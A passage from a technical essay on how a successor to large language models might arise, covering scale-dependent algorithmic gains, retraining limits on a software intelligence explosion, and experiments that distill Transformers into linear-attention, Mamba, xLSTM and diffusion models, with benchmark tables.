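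The calculation also assumes that the new method suits today's chips and has good software to run it. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes guesses that engineers can make an early, slapdash implementation perhaps 20 times as fast by fitting it to the hardware. If nobody had done that work for the new method, the 29 days would become 19 months.

### An advantage that grows with scale

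The 100-fold advantage in the two-line model was a fixed number. The change from LSTMs to Transformers did not work like that, according to Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained both kinds of network in a range of sizes on the same web text, tuned the learning rate for each kind, and recorded the lowest loss that each amount of computation could buy. The networks were tiny, with at most 29 million parameters. To reach a fairly poor loss, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern Transformer. To reach a better one, it needed 29 times as much. (The Epoch AI essay's lower figures come from an earlier version of the paper.)

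For an early Transformer, without most of the refinements added since 2017, and for an LSTM, the curves that fit the results are

$$L_{\text{Transformer}}=1.9+74.9\,C^{-0.089},\qquad L_{\text{LSTM}}=1.9+39.7\,C^{-0.067}$$

Here $C$ is the number of operations, and 1.9 is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text with certainty. Setting the two losses equal gives the number of times more computation that an LSTM needs to match a Transformer trained with $C$ operations:

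$$R(C)\approx7.7\times10^{-5}\,C^{0.328}$$

This ratio roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in computation. It is about 60 at $10^{18}$ operations, 1,300 at $10^{22}$ and 26,000 at $10^{26}$. At $g=1.3$, those leads correspond to 1.4, 2.4 and 3.4 years of progress. So if the field had used only LSTMs until 2026, and someone had then trained the first Transformer at today's scale, the jump would have been more than twice as large as at $10^{18}$ operations.

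The last figure could easily be wrong, because it extrapolates the measurements over at least eight orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues stop at the scale of 2023, about $10^{22}$ operations, where they estimate that all the improvements they considered amount to a factor of 3,360 over the LSTM. When they changed the difference between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction, that total fell to 485 or rose to 35,860. They also warn that few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, and that better settings might narrow the gap.

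A lower loss also does not translate directly into ability. Kaplan points out that the loss after pretraining measures how well a model compresses text and does not include anything it later learns from reinforcement learning. A successor that does not predict text would have no such loss to compare.

Still, an advantage that grows with scale would matter for a change made now. Suppose a successor were only as efficient as a language model at $10^{22}$ operations, but its advantage grew at the same rate as the Transformer's did. At $10^{26}$ operations it would be about 20 times as efficient, which is a year of progress. Even if it were only a tenth as efficient at $10^{22}$, it would be twice as efficient at $10^{26}$. A laboratory could therefore run a sensible small experiment and reject a better paradigm, a possibility that Gundlach and colleagues raise.

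An earlier analysis, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), treated the Transformer's advantage as a fixed multiplier and attributed about a fifth of nine years' algorithmic gains to it. Gundlach and colleagues let the advantage grow with scale and estimate that its share is 72% at the scale of 2023 (both shares are of the logarithm of the total gain). They conclude that algorithmic progress has been less smooth than the usual trend lines suggest, with long periods of small refinements between rare changes of architecture.

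Smaller changes can have the same property. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) tests a training method that enlarges the network as it learns. The method's advantage over ordinary training grew with scale, and a run with eight times the computation of any run used to fit the original curve matched the curve's prediction. This is good evidence that such trends can continue for a while, though a factor of eight is much smaller than a factor of 10,000.

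James Tillman argues in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) that a method that would give a threefold gain if found today might give a hundredfold gain if found later, when training runs are bigger. (Forethought is a research group that studies how advanced AI might change the world.) But bigger runs also make the method harder to miss. Tillman imagines a world that had never discovered the Transformer, where someone builds a very bad one in 2026. It might be 100 times better than an LSTM, when a good one would be 1,000 times better, and everybody would still notice it.

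The biggest jumps would therefore come from good methods that stay untried at scale for some other reason, such as a bad result in a small test.

A laboratory that did move straight from $10^{22}$ to $10^{26}$ operations would also have to guess how to divide the computation between a larger network and more training data. The language-model industry followed a 2020 rule that put too much into size, until researchers at DeepMind corrected it in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla. Byrnes suggests that the mistake lasted because it did little harm until runs became huge, and because finding it took many expensive runs. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the old rule wastes a factor of 3.7 in computation at the scale of 2023. Their formula gives a factor of about 130 at $10^{26}$, enough to cancel a hundredfold advantage. So the first giant run of a new paradigm could disappoint, and most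 of the jump could come months later, when somebody corrects the division between size and data.

Byrnes finds support for a sudden change in the same history. He estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the right settings for it, changes to the learning algorithm have made training at most about ten times as efficient since 2018, or some 30% a year. He takes this as a sign that people get close to the best possible version of a method fairly soon, so a new paradigm would not need long refinement. He says the analogy is not strong evidence either way. The estimate leaves out better data, longer texts and the training that produced reasoning models, which he counts separately and considers important.

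### When each improvement needs a new training run

None of these calculations requires AI to do any research. Tom Davidson of Forethought instead assumes that AI has just taken over all of it, and asks whether progress could then keep accelerating through better software alone, with a fixed stock of chips. He calls such acceleration a software intelligence explosion. One objection is that training a new generation of AI takes months, however quickly its designers think.

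Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) supposes that the first fully capable AI researcher took $10^{29}$ operations and 100 days to train, and that the same chips are then used to improve it. If research effort stayed at its first-day level, software efficiency would double in about 35 days, roughly ten times the current pace. After three such doublings, research itself would go twice as fast.

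If every improvement took effect immediately, without retraining, capabilities in this model would go to infinity in about 5 months, though in reality they would reach some limit first. If half of the computation has to go into retraining, it takes 16 months. Starting from a 30-day training run instead, it takes 5 months without retraining and 10 months with it.

Davidson also made a simpler calculation, in which retraining hardly matters. Without retraining, the pace of research doubles after every five doublings of software. Retraining raises that to six, because developers must use one doubling of efficiency to halve the length of the training run instead of making the AI more capable, so acceleration takes only about 20% longer. The results differ because in the simpler calculation training runs shorten gradually as research speeds up, while the other calculation starts with fast research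 and a run that still takes 100 days. Davidson concludes that the more sudden the automation of research is, the more retraining slows the progress that follows.

The same reasoning applies to a sudden change of paradigm, because developers would have had no time to learn how to train the new systems quickly. His 16 months may even be too short for that case. In the model, training accumulates, so every day of retraining adds to the $10^{29}$ operations already spent. This makes sense only if each new method can continue from the old weights. A successor that can't use them would have to start from zero. Ege Erdil has built a variant in which every new model starts from scratch. But a much better method could start again quickly. On the same chips, one that is 100 times as efficient would repeat a 100-day run in a day.

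A fixed stock of chips creates a different problem, because gains that grow with scale stop growing. In September 2026, Davidson wrote that this "could very plausibly block" a software intelligence explosion. By November, Davidson (2026) guessed in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the effect was small. He argues that AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, and that computing power does not grow enough in that time to inflate the figures much. A successor to large language models would be less constrained in any case, because its share of the chips can grow from ten to 100,000 even if the total stays the same.

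### The paradigm tax

AI systems that do research know the current paradigm far better than they would know a new one. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson calls the resulting loss of ability a "paradigm tax". He expects that when a company could make about as much research progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers, the AIs will still need much more data than people do to learn anything new. Today's language models are trained on 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person ever takes in.

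An AI that needs many examples to learn understands the Transformer because it trained on millions of posts, tutorials and programs by people who have used it. A method that the AI invented last month has no such literature. The AI could add papers about the method to the next model's training data, but a handful of papers would not teach that model as much as millions of varied examples did. So such an AI might match human researchers on the old paradigm but fall behind them again on the new one.

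Companies can deal with the tax by generating large numbers of examples of the new method, or by making AI better at learning from few. Davidson thinks this would slow progress without preventing it from accelerating. Two successive advances that would have taken four months and one month might instead take six months and one and a half. He would be surprised if this and a related problem, the lack of training data better than the best human work, more than doubled the length of the whole process. He expects AI eventually to learn new paradigms much faster than people can, since thousands of copies could practise at once.

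How much of its advantage the AI would lose depends on the kind of successor. It would lose little with a hybrid model, because most of what people have written about Transformers would still apply. With a brain-like learner it could lose most of its advantage, unless Byrnes is right that the existing neuroscience papers will become useful. Davidson's argument also assumes that AIs match human researchers within the present paradigm. He says that if this takes another ten years and a new paradigm comes first, it is much harder to predict what AI will be bad at.

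AI research is still far from the full automation in his retraining model, but AI already affects its pace somewhat. According to AP's (2026) report on an analysis by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

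The two-line model has no separate term for automated research, so its effects are included in $g$ and $s$. If it doubled both, a successor that inherited nothing would catch up in 1.2 years instead of 2.35. Its final 100-fold lead would then equal only nine months of progress in language models, because they would be improving twice as fast. The paradigm tax would make automated research favor language models. If AI doubled the pace of work on language models and did nothing for the successor, $g$ would be 2.6, and a successor with $s=3$ would need ten years to catch up. A successor with enough chips for $s=12$ would still catch up in about five months.

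## Experiments that convert a trained Transformer to another architecture

In the two-line model, inherited knowledge cut a successor's starting distance from 4 orders of magnitude to 0.5. Those figures were invented, but researchers have measured a reduction of about that size for successors that stay close to today's language models. They take a trained Transformer, replace most or all of its attention layers with a mechanism that needs less computation, and train the new network until it works nearly as well as the original.

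### Two kinds of memory

A Transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token by itself. These conversions replace only the attention layers.

For the token at position $t$, an attention layer computes three vectors of $d$ numbers each: a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. The query works like a search term, the key like the label on a file, and the value like the file's contents. In the standard form, softmax attention, the output is a weighted average of all the values so far:

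$$o_t=\sum_{i\le t}w_{t,i}\,v_i,\qquad w_{t,i}=\frac{e^{\,q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt d}}{\sum_{j\le t}e^{\,q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}$$

The exponential can make the weights very unequal, so one good match supplies almost all of the output. But the model has to store every earlier key and value, and compare each new query with all the keys. A text twice as long needs twice the memory and about four times as much computation for attention.

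Linear attention replaces the exponential with a simple product, $\phi(q)^\top\phi(k)$, where $\phi$ is some function that transforms a vector. If the layer also drops the division, the query comes out of the sum:

$$o_t=\sum_{i\le t}v_i\,\phi(k_i)^\top\phi(q_t)=S_t\,\phi(q_t),\qquad S_t=S_{t-1}+v_t\,\phi(k_t)^\top$$

The layer now has to keep only the grid of numbers $S_t$. With $d=128$, the grid holds 16,384 numbers, however long the text is. Softmax attention keeps 256 numbers per token, which comes to 8.4 million for a text of 32,768 tokens, or 512 times as many as the grid holds.

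The saving comes with a loss of detail, because the layer adds everything into the same grid. For example, if keys have two numbers, values have one, and $\phi$ changes nothing, storing 10 under the key (1, 0) and then 20 under the key (0.6, 0.8) makes $S$ equal to (22, 16). Looking up the first key now returns 22 instead of 10, and looking up the second returns 26 instead of 20, because the keys overlap. Softmax attention would have kept the two pairs separate. With vectors of 128 numbers, at most 128 keys can avoid overlapping, and a long text has far more tokens than that.

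Newer designs limit the damage. Gated DeltaNet first removes what the memory already holds under the new key, and then writes:

$$S_t=\alpha_tS_{t-1}\big(I-\beta_tk_tk_t^\top\big)+\beta_tv_tk_t^\top$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $\alpha_t$ controls how much of the old contents survives, and $\beta_t$ controls how strongly the layer writes. The network computes new values of both for each token. If both equal 1 in the example, the two look-ups return 18.4 and 20, so the newer entry is exact but the older one is still wrong.

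State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, arrive at almost the same computation from the mathematics of systems that change over time:

$$h_t=A_th_{t-1}+B_tx_t,\qquad y_t=C_t^\top h_t$$

If $A_t$ is the identity matrix, then $B_t$, $C_t$ and $x_t$ act as the key, the query and the value. A trained attention layer already has weights that produce keys, queries and values, so those weights can produce $B_t$, $C_t$ and $x_t$ in the new layer.

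### How a conversion works

Raje and colleagues used a four-step procedure to convert Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters, and Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-RL, which has about 7.6 billion. Each model has 36 attention layers.

1. **Copy the old network.** They kept every fourth attention layer and put Gated DeltaNet in place of the other 27. The feed-forward layers, the output layer and the embeddings (the vectors that stand for each token) stayed as they were. The old weights for queries, keys and values became the starting weights of the new layers, and only the gates and a few other small parts started fresh.
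2. **Match the hidden states.** Over 100 million tokens of ordinary text, they trained each new layer to reproduce the output of the layer it had replaced. The loss is the squared distance $\|h_t-\hat h_t\|^2$ between the teacher's vector and the student's. After this step the student writes coherent sentences, but they are inaccurate and unrelated to the prompt.
3. **Match the output probabilities on fixed text.** Over another 900 million tokens, they trained the whole student to reduce its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the teacher. This corrects the errors that build up when 27 slightly inaccurate layers feed into one another.
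4. **Correct the student on its own text.** Over 2 billion tokens, the student answered prompts, and the teacher supplied its probabilities at every position of each answer.

For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $H$ tokens, the last step minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim p_\theta}\left[\frac1H\sum_{t=1}^{H}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

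The student's distribution now comes first in the divergence, so the heaviest penalties are for tokens with high probability under the student and low probability under the teacher. The answers were initially limited to 512 tokens, and the limit doubled whenever progress stalled, up to about 32,000.

This step is especially useful with a fixed-size memory, because a wrong token goes into $S_t$ and affects every later prediction. Raje and colleagues print one solution to a school mathematics competition problem that is about 10,000 tokens long. A model that went irretrievably wrong once per 1,000 tokens would finish a solution of that length about once in 22,000 attempts. If it made one such error per 10,000 tokens, it would finish 37% of the time.

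They tested the step by training three copies of the Qwen student on 400 million more tokens each. All three copies learned from the teacher's probabilities, but on different text. The copy that trained on its own answers then solved 33.3% of the problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), compared with 17.5% for the copy that trained on the teacher's answers and 17.1% for the copy that trained on text from existing datasets. So saved answers from the old model helped hardly more than ordinary text in this step. The developer of a successor would need to run the old model and read its probabilities.

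### What the students recovered

The table gives percentage scores for both teachers and both students. Retrieval means finding planted facts, such as code numbers, in up to 32,000 tokens of filler.

| Test | Qwen3-4B | Its student | MiMo-7B-RL | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, average | 99.9 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 97.7 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 92.3 | 83.2 | 80.2 | 84.8 |
| GSM-Plus (altered versions) | 72.8 | 63.8 | 61.6 | 63.5 |
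| GSM-Symbolic (new names and numbers) | 83.2 | 65.9 | 71.6 | 65.7 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 96.4 | 92.0 | 97.0 | 93.8 |
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 73.8 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 65.4 |
| AIME 2024, eight attempts | 86.7 | 80.0 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2025, one attempt | 63.7 | 40.4 | 67.9 | 47.5 |
| AIME 2025, eight attempts | 80.0 | 63.3 | 83.3 | 73.3 |
| Mathematics, average | 81.1 | 67.6 | 77.3 | 72.2 |
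| MMLU (general knowledge) | 70.1 | 57.2 | 57.2 | 54.6 |

On average, the students kept 83% and 93% of their teachers' scores in mathematics. Xiaomi had trained MiMo's reasoning with reinforcement learning, and MiMo's student reproduced most of the result without reinforcement learning of its own. What a language model learns in both stages of training can therefore carry over to a new architecture.

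The Qwen student could still solve most of the AIME 2024 problems that its teacher could, but less reliably. It scored 21 points below the teacher with one attempt at each problem, and less than 7 points below with eight attempts.

It also lost 13 points on MMLU, possibly because the fourth step concentrated on mathematics and retrieval and gave it too little practice with general knowledge. Raje and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off in favour of long texts. The near-perfect retrieval scores are also less surprising because the prompts for that step included synthetic retrieval tasks much like those in the test, although the researchers filtered out overlapping passages.

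Earlier conversions did much worse on these tests. Raje and colleagues tested several models from other groups. The best on retrieval kept 68% of its teacher's score, and the highest average in mathematics was 21.6%. Most of those models had weaker teachers, so the fairest comparison is with HypeNet-5B, which was also converted from Qwen3-4B. It scored 58% on retrieval and 6.4% in mathematics. Its developers had not trained it to reason in writing, but the teacher scored 58.5% in mathematics even without written reasoning.

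*Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (Chen, Thai and colleagues, 2026) describes HypeNet as comparable to the original Transformers. That description is fair for short tests of everyday reasoning and knowledge, where HypeNet-5B kept 94% of its teacher's average score, against 87% for the newer student. Which conversion looks better depends on what people want to use the model for.

### The price

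Chen and colleagues used 2.3 billion tokens, which they say is less than 0.01% of the text Alibaba used to pretrain the Qwen3 models. That implies more than 23 trillion tokens of pretraining for the teacher, at least about 7,600 times the 3 billion used in the newer conversion.

Counting tokens understates the computation a little, because in the fourth step the computer has to write each token, run the teacher on it and then train the student on it. A common rule of thumb is two operations per parameter to process or write a token and six to train on one. By that rule, the whole conversion took about a 4,000th of the computation used to pretrain the teacher. That is a reduction of 3.6 orders of magnitude, close to the 3.5 from inherited knowledge in the two-line model. Raje and colleagues ran the conversion on three or four Nvidia H100 or H200 chips at a time.

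The saving applies only to someone who already has the teacher, and the student is somewhat worse. The size of the saving has also depended on the method. Raje and colleagues mention one earlier conversion that did preserve long reasoning, but it kept half of the attention layers and used 150 billion tokens, 50 times as many as theirs.

### What the smaller memory loses

In *Attention to Mamba* (2026), Moudgil, Huang and colleagues at Apple replaced all the attention in Pythia-1B, an open Transformer with a billion parameters, with Mamba layers. They first trained a small network inside each layer to act as $\phi$, so that linear attention would imitate the original softmax attention. They then used the result as the starting point for a Mamba layer. In the first version of the paper, an error kept part of the new layer from training properly. The results given here are the corrected ones.

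The student reached a perplexity of 14.01, against 13.86 for the teacher. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and a value of 14 is equivalent to choosing among 14 equally likely tokens. The conversion used 10 billion tokens, a thirtieth of the 300 billion used to train the teacher. Perplexity stayed above 100 when the teacher was distilled straight into a Mamba network without this preparation.

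The comparison probably favors the student slightly, because the test text came from the same collection as the student's training text, and the teacher did not get a final round of training on that collection. The gap was larger on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the student got 32.7% right and the teacher 42.1%. In about 80% of the passages the missing word has already appeared, so it helps to look back precisely, which models with a fixed-size memory do badly.

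Keeping a few attention layers reduces this loss. In *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how many a model needs. They replaced every attention layer in a model, put one back, retrained briefly and recorded how much closer the student came to its teacher. They did this for each layer in turn and kept the most useful ones. The table shows the resulting students' scores on RULER, a test of recall from long texts with a top score of 1.

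| Attention layers kept | Student of Llama-3.2-3B | Student of Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 33% | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.91 |

The number of attention layers hardly affected scores on tests of everyday reasoning, and one layer was enough to come close to the teacher's score. Even a model that could look back over only 16 tokens did well on these tests. A developer who relied on such short tests could easily conclude that attention was unnecessary.

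The choice of layers also mattered. When Li and colleagues kept a quarter of the layers at even intervals, the scores fell from 0.75 to 0.46 for Llama and from 0.86 to 0.69 for Qwen. Raje and colleagues also spaced their layers evenly, but their student models retrieved facts almost perfectly. Training the student on retrieval and on text it generated itself may make up for a poor choice of layers, though the two groups used different models and tests.

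Larger models seem to lose less in conversion. With a quarter of the layers kept, a student of Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.86 against its teacher's 0.94, while a student of the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 0.54 against 0.87. This is a hopeful sign for converting models as large as the leading ones, but the evidence comes from a single family of small models.

### Can the student replace its teacher?

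Because an average score can hide a serious failure, *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (Hauzenberger, Schmidinger and colleagues, 2026) counts the tests on which a student does at least as well as its teacher, within a tolerance $\alpha$. It reports the smallest tolerance at which the student passes half of the tests. Zero means that the student equals or beats its teacher on at least half of them, while a tolerance of 1 allows any shortfall.

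Their students use xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM with a memory much like that of linear attention. Each new layer combines this memory with exact attention to the first four tokens and the last 512. On tests that require a written answer, such as mathematics and programming, the student of Llama 3.1 8B needed a tolerance of 0 and the student of Olmo 3 7B needed 0.01, while two earlier conversions by other groups needed 1. Students of chat models did slightly less well, needing 0.02 for Llama and 0.05 for Qwen2.5-7B.

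Half the tests is a low bar for a replacement, since a student could score 0 on this measure and still fail badly on the other half. Hauzenberger and colleagues report that gaps remain in finding facts in long texts and in scientific reasoning. These students would be good substitutes only for some uses.

They made the chat students by training four specialists separately, for mathematics, science, programming and conversation, and averaging their weights. This worked well for mathematics and programming and improved the Llama student's ability to follow instructions, but it made both students worse at science. Averaging the weights of specialists that began from the same network can evidently still work after a change of architecture, so several teams could share the work of converting a model.

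A converted model can still predict text well when the conversion has damaged its other abilities. In *Stuck on "A"*, Bao (2026) replaced 21 of the 28 attention layers in Qwen3-0.6B, using one rented graphics card. The converted model's loss on ordinary text came within 0.13 of the original's. But on C-Eval, a Chinese multiple-choice test where guessing would give 25%, it scored 28.8%, compared with about 50.6% for the original.

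To find out why, Bao took 161 other questions and asked each one four times, reordering the options each time. The student chose "A" 81% of the time, and on 106 of the questions it gave the same letter all four times. A short round of training, mostly on multiple-choice questions, raised the C-Eval score to 41.3%. Much of the knowledge had therefore survived, but the student could no longer connect it to a letter. This is one experiment on a very small model, but it is a reason not to judge a new architecture by its loss alone.

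### Weights against outputs

These students inherit both weights and outputs, so their success does not show which of the two matters more. *The Mamba in the Llama* (Wang, Paliotta and colleagues, 2024) provides early evidence by comparing two students, each made by replacing half of the attention layers in the chat model Zephyr-7B with Mamba layers. One student's new layers started from the old attention weights, and the other's started from random numbers. Training was otherwise the same, and both students used the teacher's outputs.

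| Test | With the old attention weights | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (guessing gives 25) | 48.0 | 26.2 |
| HellaSwag (guessing gives 25) | 75.1 | 27.9 |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 6.7 | 1.0 |

The second student was useless, even though, according to the method's description, it still had the teacher's feed-forward layers. The teacher's outputs did not make up for the missing weights, but the training budget was small, and a much longer run might have closed the gap. The experiment shows that inheriting weights greatly reduces the training needed, but not how much a student could learn from outputs without them.

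Bao's student is a partial counterexample. Attempts to transplant the attention weights had failed, so its new layers started without them and learned by matching the teacher's hidden states, as in the second step above. After further distillation, the student predicted text nearly as well as its teacher. Copying the attention weights may therefore be unnecessary if a developer can train each new layer to match the old one, though this still requires access to the old model's internals.

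In *Attention Bridge*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) copied no weights. They trained a Mamba network from random weights to classify images, with a Transformer as the teacher. With a fifth of the usual training images, the student reached 47.0% accuracy alone, 54.0% when it learned from the teacher's output probabilities, and 60.7% when it also learned to match some of the teacher's internal vectors. With the full set of images, however, matching the teacher for too long limited the student. This gives modest support to Sutton's worry that an inheritance can hold a learner back, although here developers could stop the matching earlier.

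In language models, most of the knowledge seems to come from the copied weights. In the Apple experiment, nine tenths of the training after the copying was next-token prediction without the teacher. Hauzenberger and colleagues got better results when they gave next-token prediction a weight of 0.9 and the teacher's probabilities 0.1 than when they used the probabilities alone. The teacher's probabilities mattered more for long reasoning, where using them to correct the student's own text roughly doubled its AIME 2024 score compared with the alternatives.

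### A short distance and a ceiling

All the language-model students closely resemble their teachers. They split text into the same tokens, start from the same embeddings and feed-forward layers, and predict the next token. In the converted Qwen3-4B, the new layers hold 1.14 billion of the 4.55 billion parameters, so three quarters of the network was in place before any training. None of the students has much more than 8 billion parameters, though companies have trained larger hybrid models from scratch. Other groups have used similar shortcuts to turn Transformers into diffusion models, but nobody could convert a Transformer this way into the kind of learner Byrnes has in mind.

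The procedure is also meant to recover the teacher's ability, not exceed it. Raje and colleagues used the original model as the teacher instead of a stronger one because they wanted to restore what the conversion had damaged. Where a student did beat its teacher, new training material is a plausible reason. For example, MiMo's student answered every question that asked for several facts planted in 32,000 tokens of text, while its teacher answered 76%, but the student had just been trained on such tasks.

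The new models' advantage is efficiency. At 128,000 tokens, the students of Qwen and MiMo need about a quarter of the memory their teachers use for earlier text, and a busy server can produce about twice as many tokens a second. Apple's student, which has no attention layers, was slower than its teacher with texts of 1,000 tokens but 8.5 times as fast with 16,000. Handling long texts more efficiently could make it practical to let a model reason for longer or practise more during reinforcement learning. That might eventually make a converted model better than its teacher, but none of these experiments tested this.

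It is also unclear whether a converted model is as good as one trained in the new architecture from the start. The 2024 students outperformed several Mamba and hybrid models that other developers had trained from scratch on trillions of tokens, but those models were also trained on different data. Chen and colleagues say converted hybrids typically do worse than hybrids trained from scratch. They value conversion mainly because it lets groups without large budgets test ideas.

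Such tests could make a change of architecture smoother. Laboratories could put a new mechanism into an existing model and see within weeks whether it worked, instead of having to choose between a tiny experiment and an enormous training run. Still, a successful conversion would show only that the new mechanism can carry abilities a Transformer has already learned, not how well it learns from raw text at $10^{26}$ operations. An advantage like the one Transformers gained over LSTMs would appear only in such a training run.

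## Experiments that change how a trained model generates text

A diffusion language model fills in or revises many positions at once, so converting a next-token model into one means training it on a different task. Such conversions have taken far more training than replacing attention layers.

### Filling in blanks

Most diffusion language models learn by masking. Developers take a passage $x$, pick a fraction $r$ between 0 and 1 at random, and replace about that share of the tokens with blanks. The network takes in the whole damaged passage $\tilde x$, including whatever follows each blank, and gives probabilities for the missing tokens. In the simplest version, the loss is

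$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb E_{r,\,x,\,\tilde x}\left[\frac1r\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{blanks}}-\log p_\theta(x^i\mid\tilde x)\right]$$

Here $x^i$ is the original token at position $i$. Dividing by $r$ makes up for the varying number of missing tokens, so when only a tenth are missing, each one counts ten times.

A diffusion model learns to fill in blanks, which can fall in 1,023 different patterns in a passage of ten tokens. Next-token prediction makes only ten tasks from the same passage, so a diffusion model has much more to learn from the same text.

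The model starts from a row of blanks, and filling in too many at once causes mistakes. Suppose "She moved to" comes before two blanks, and "New York" and "Los Angeles" are equally likely. If the model picks the two words independently, half of its answers will be "New Angeles" or "Los York". A common safeguard is to accept only tokens with a probability above, say, 0.95. Neither blank has a token that likely here, so the model fills in just one, and the other word is then nearly certain.

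### Why the old weights still help

In "She parked the car", a next-token model predicts *car* at the position of *the*, whereas a diffusion model must predict it at the blank where *car* belongs. If developers read each prediction from one position earlier, the next-token model already provides a usable prediction for the blank.

*Unifusion* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps by making two diffusion models from GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 124 million parameters. The first used the shifted outputs directly as guesses at the original tokens. The second treated them as a related probability that also depends on the damaged token now in that position. The first model's average loss over the first 2,000 updates was 48.6% lower than the second's, and the second took about 10,000 updates to catch up.

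The old network also has to start using the text that follows a blank. Jiang and colleagues revealed that text gradually. At update $k$, each later token was visible with probability $k/10{,}000$, so all later tokens were visible after 10,000 updates.

Ordinary text never contains the blank token, so the weights that represent it shrink towards zero during the original training. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *LLaDA2.0* that inheriting these weights could make the conversion unstable. They added random noise to the weights early in the conversion training, because resetting them might have damaged other weights. They also mention an earlier project, RND1, whose developers had to limit changes to certain layers to stop the model from forgetting facts.

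Dream 7B, a diffusion model from 2025, was an early success. Its developers started from the next-token model Qwen2.5-7B. *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared Dream with LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model trained from scratch, on six tests of mathematics and programming. Dream averaged 58.7% and LLaDA averaged 41.8%. The two models also had different training data, so inheritance may not explain the whole gap.

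Dream still scored lower than its source, Qwen, on some tests. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (Qin, Abdelraheem and colleagues, 2026) compared the chat versions of both models with the same limit on answer length. Dream scored 63.0% on following instructions and 57.1% on a programming test, while Qwen scored 75.3% and 69.0%. Dream was slightly ahead in competition mathematics, with 38.4% against 36.6%.

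### Conversion at 100 billion parameters

Earlier conversions had stopped at about 30 billion parameters. Bie and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Ant Group, converted one model with 16 billion parameters and another with 100 billion. They used block diffusion, in which a model writes blocks of text from left to right but fills in the tokens within a block in parallel. A next-token model is then simply a block diffusion model with blocks of one token, which gave them a way to convert it in three phases:

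1. **Widen the blocks.** They raised the block size from 1 to 4, 32, 64 and finally 4,096 tokens, with some training at each size. At the end, a whole training passage was a single block.
2. **Train at full width.** Most of the training on large amounts of text took place here. It is also cheaper per passage, because training with small blocks requires an undamaged copy of the text alongside the damaged one.
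3. **Narrow the blocks again.** They reduced the size in steps to about 32 tokens. Small blocks let the model reuse its computations on earlier text and write answers of any length.

Bie and colleagues left out a technique that had helped only with smaller amounts of training data, which suggests that the conversion took more than 100 billion tokens. That would be over 30 times the 3 billion tokens that Raje and colleagues needed to replace attention layers, though their models were much smaller.

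The table compares the chat versions of the converted models with those of their sources, Ling-mini-2.0 and Ling-flash-2.0. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Ling-mini | LLaDA2.0-mini | Ling-flash | LLaDA2.0-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 47 tests | 65.8 | 64.3 | 72.2 | 73.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 82.2 | 80.5 | 88.0 | 87.7 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 56.8 | 48.0 | 67.1 | 62.0 |
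| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 79.9 | 64.2 | 87.6 | 82.3 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 47.7 | 36.7 | 55.9 | 60.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 86.0 | 86.6 | 86.0 | 94.5 |
| BFCL (use of software tools) | 54.0 | 70.9 | 67.6 | 75.4 |

The larger model beat its source on 25 of the 47 tests, including 9 of the 13 programming tests but only 3 of the 10 knowledge tests. Its average score was close to that of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a next-token model from Alibaba, which scored 73.6%. Bie and colleagues think the results suggest that diffusion suits structured work such as programming. They may be right, but they also gave the converted models their own chat training, which may account for some of the gains and losses.

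The difference in speed is clearer. On four programming and mathematics tests, the fastest version of the larger model wrote 535 tokens a second, compared with 256 and 237 for the two next-token models. That version had extra training to make it more certain of tokens it already predicted correctly, without which it wrote 383 tokens a second.

Going faster than that reduces accuracy. When Bie and colleagues lowered the smaller model's acceptance threshold from 0.95 to 0.85, the model generated 3.31 tokens per run of the network instead of 2.55, but its average score on a selection of tests fell from 70.2% to 67.9%.

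### From scratch, from old weights, and with a constraint

Yang and colleagues, working mainly at the chip company Nvidia, went further from the original method. Their model, Sigma, has no blanks. It represents each token by 16 numbers $e$ and learns to remove random noise $\varepsilon$ from them:

$$z=\alpha e+\sigma\varepsilon,\qquad \alpha^2+\sigma^2=1$$

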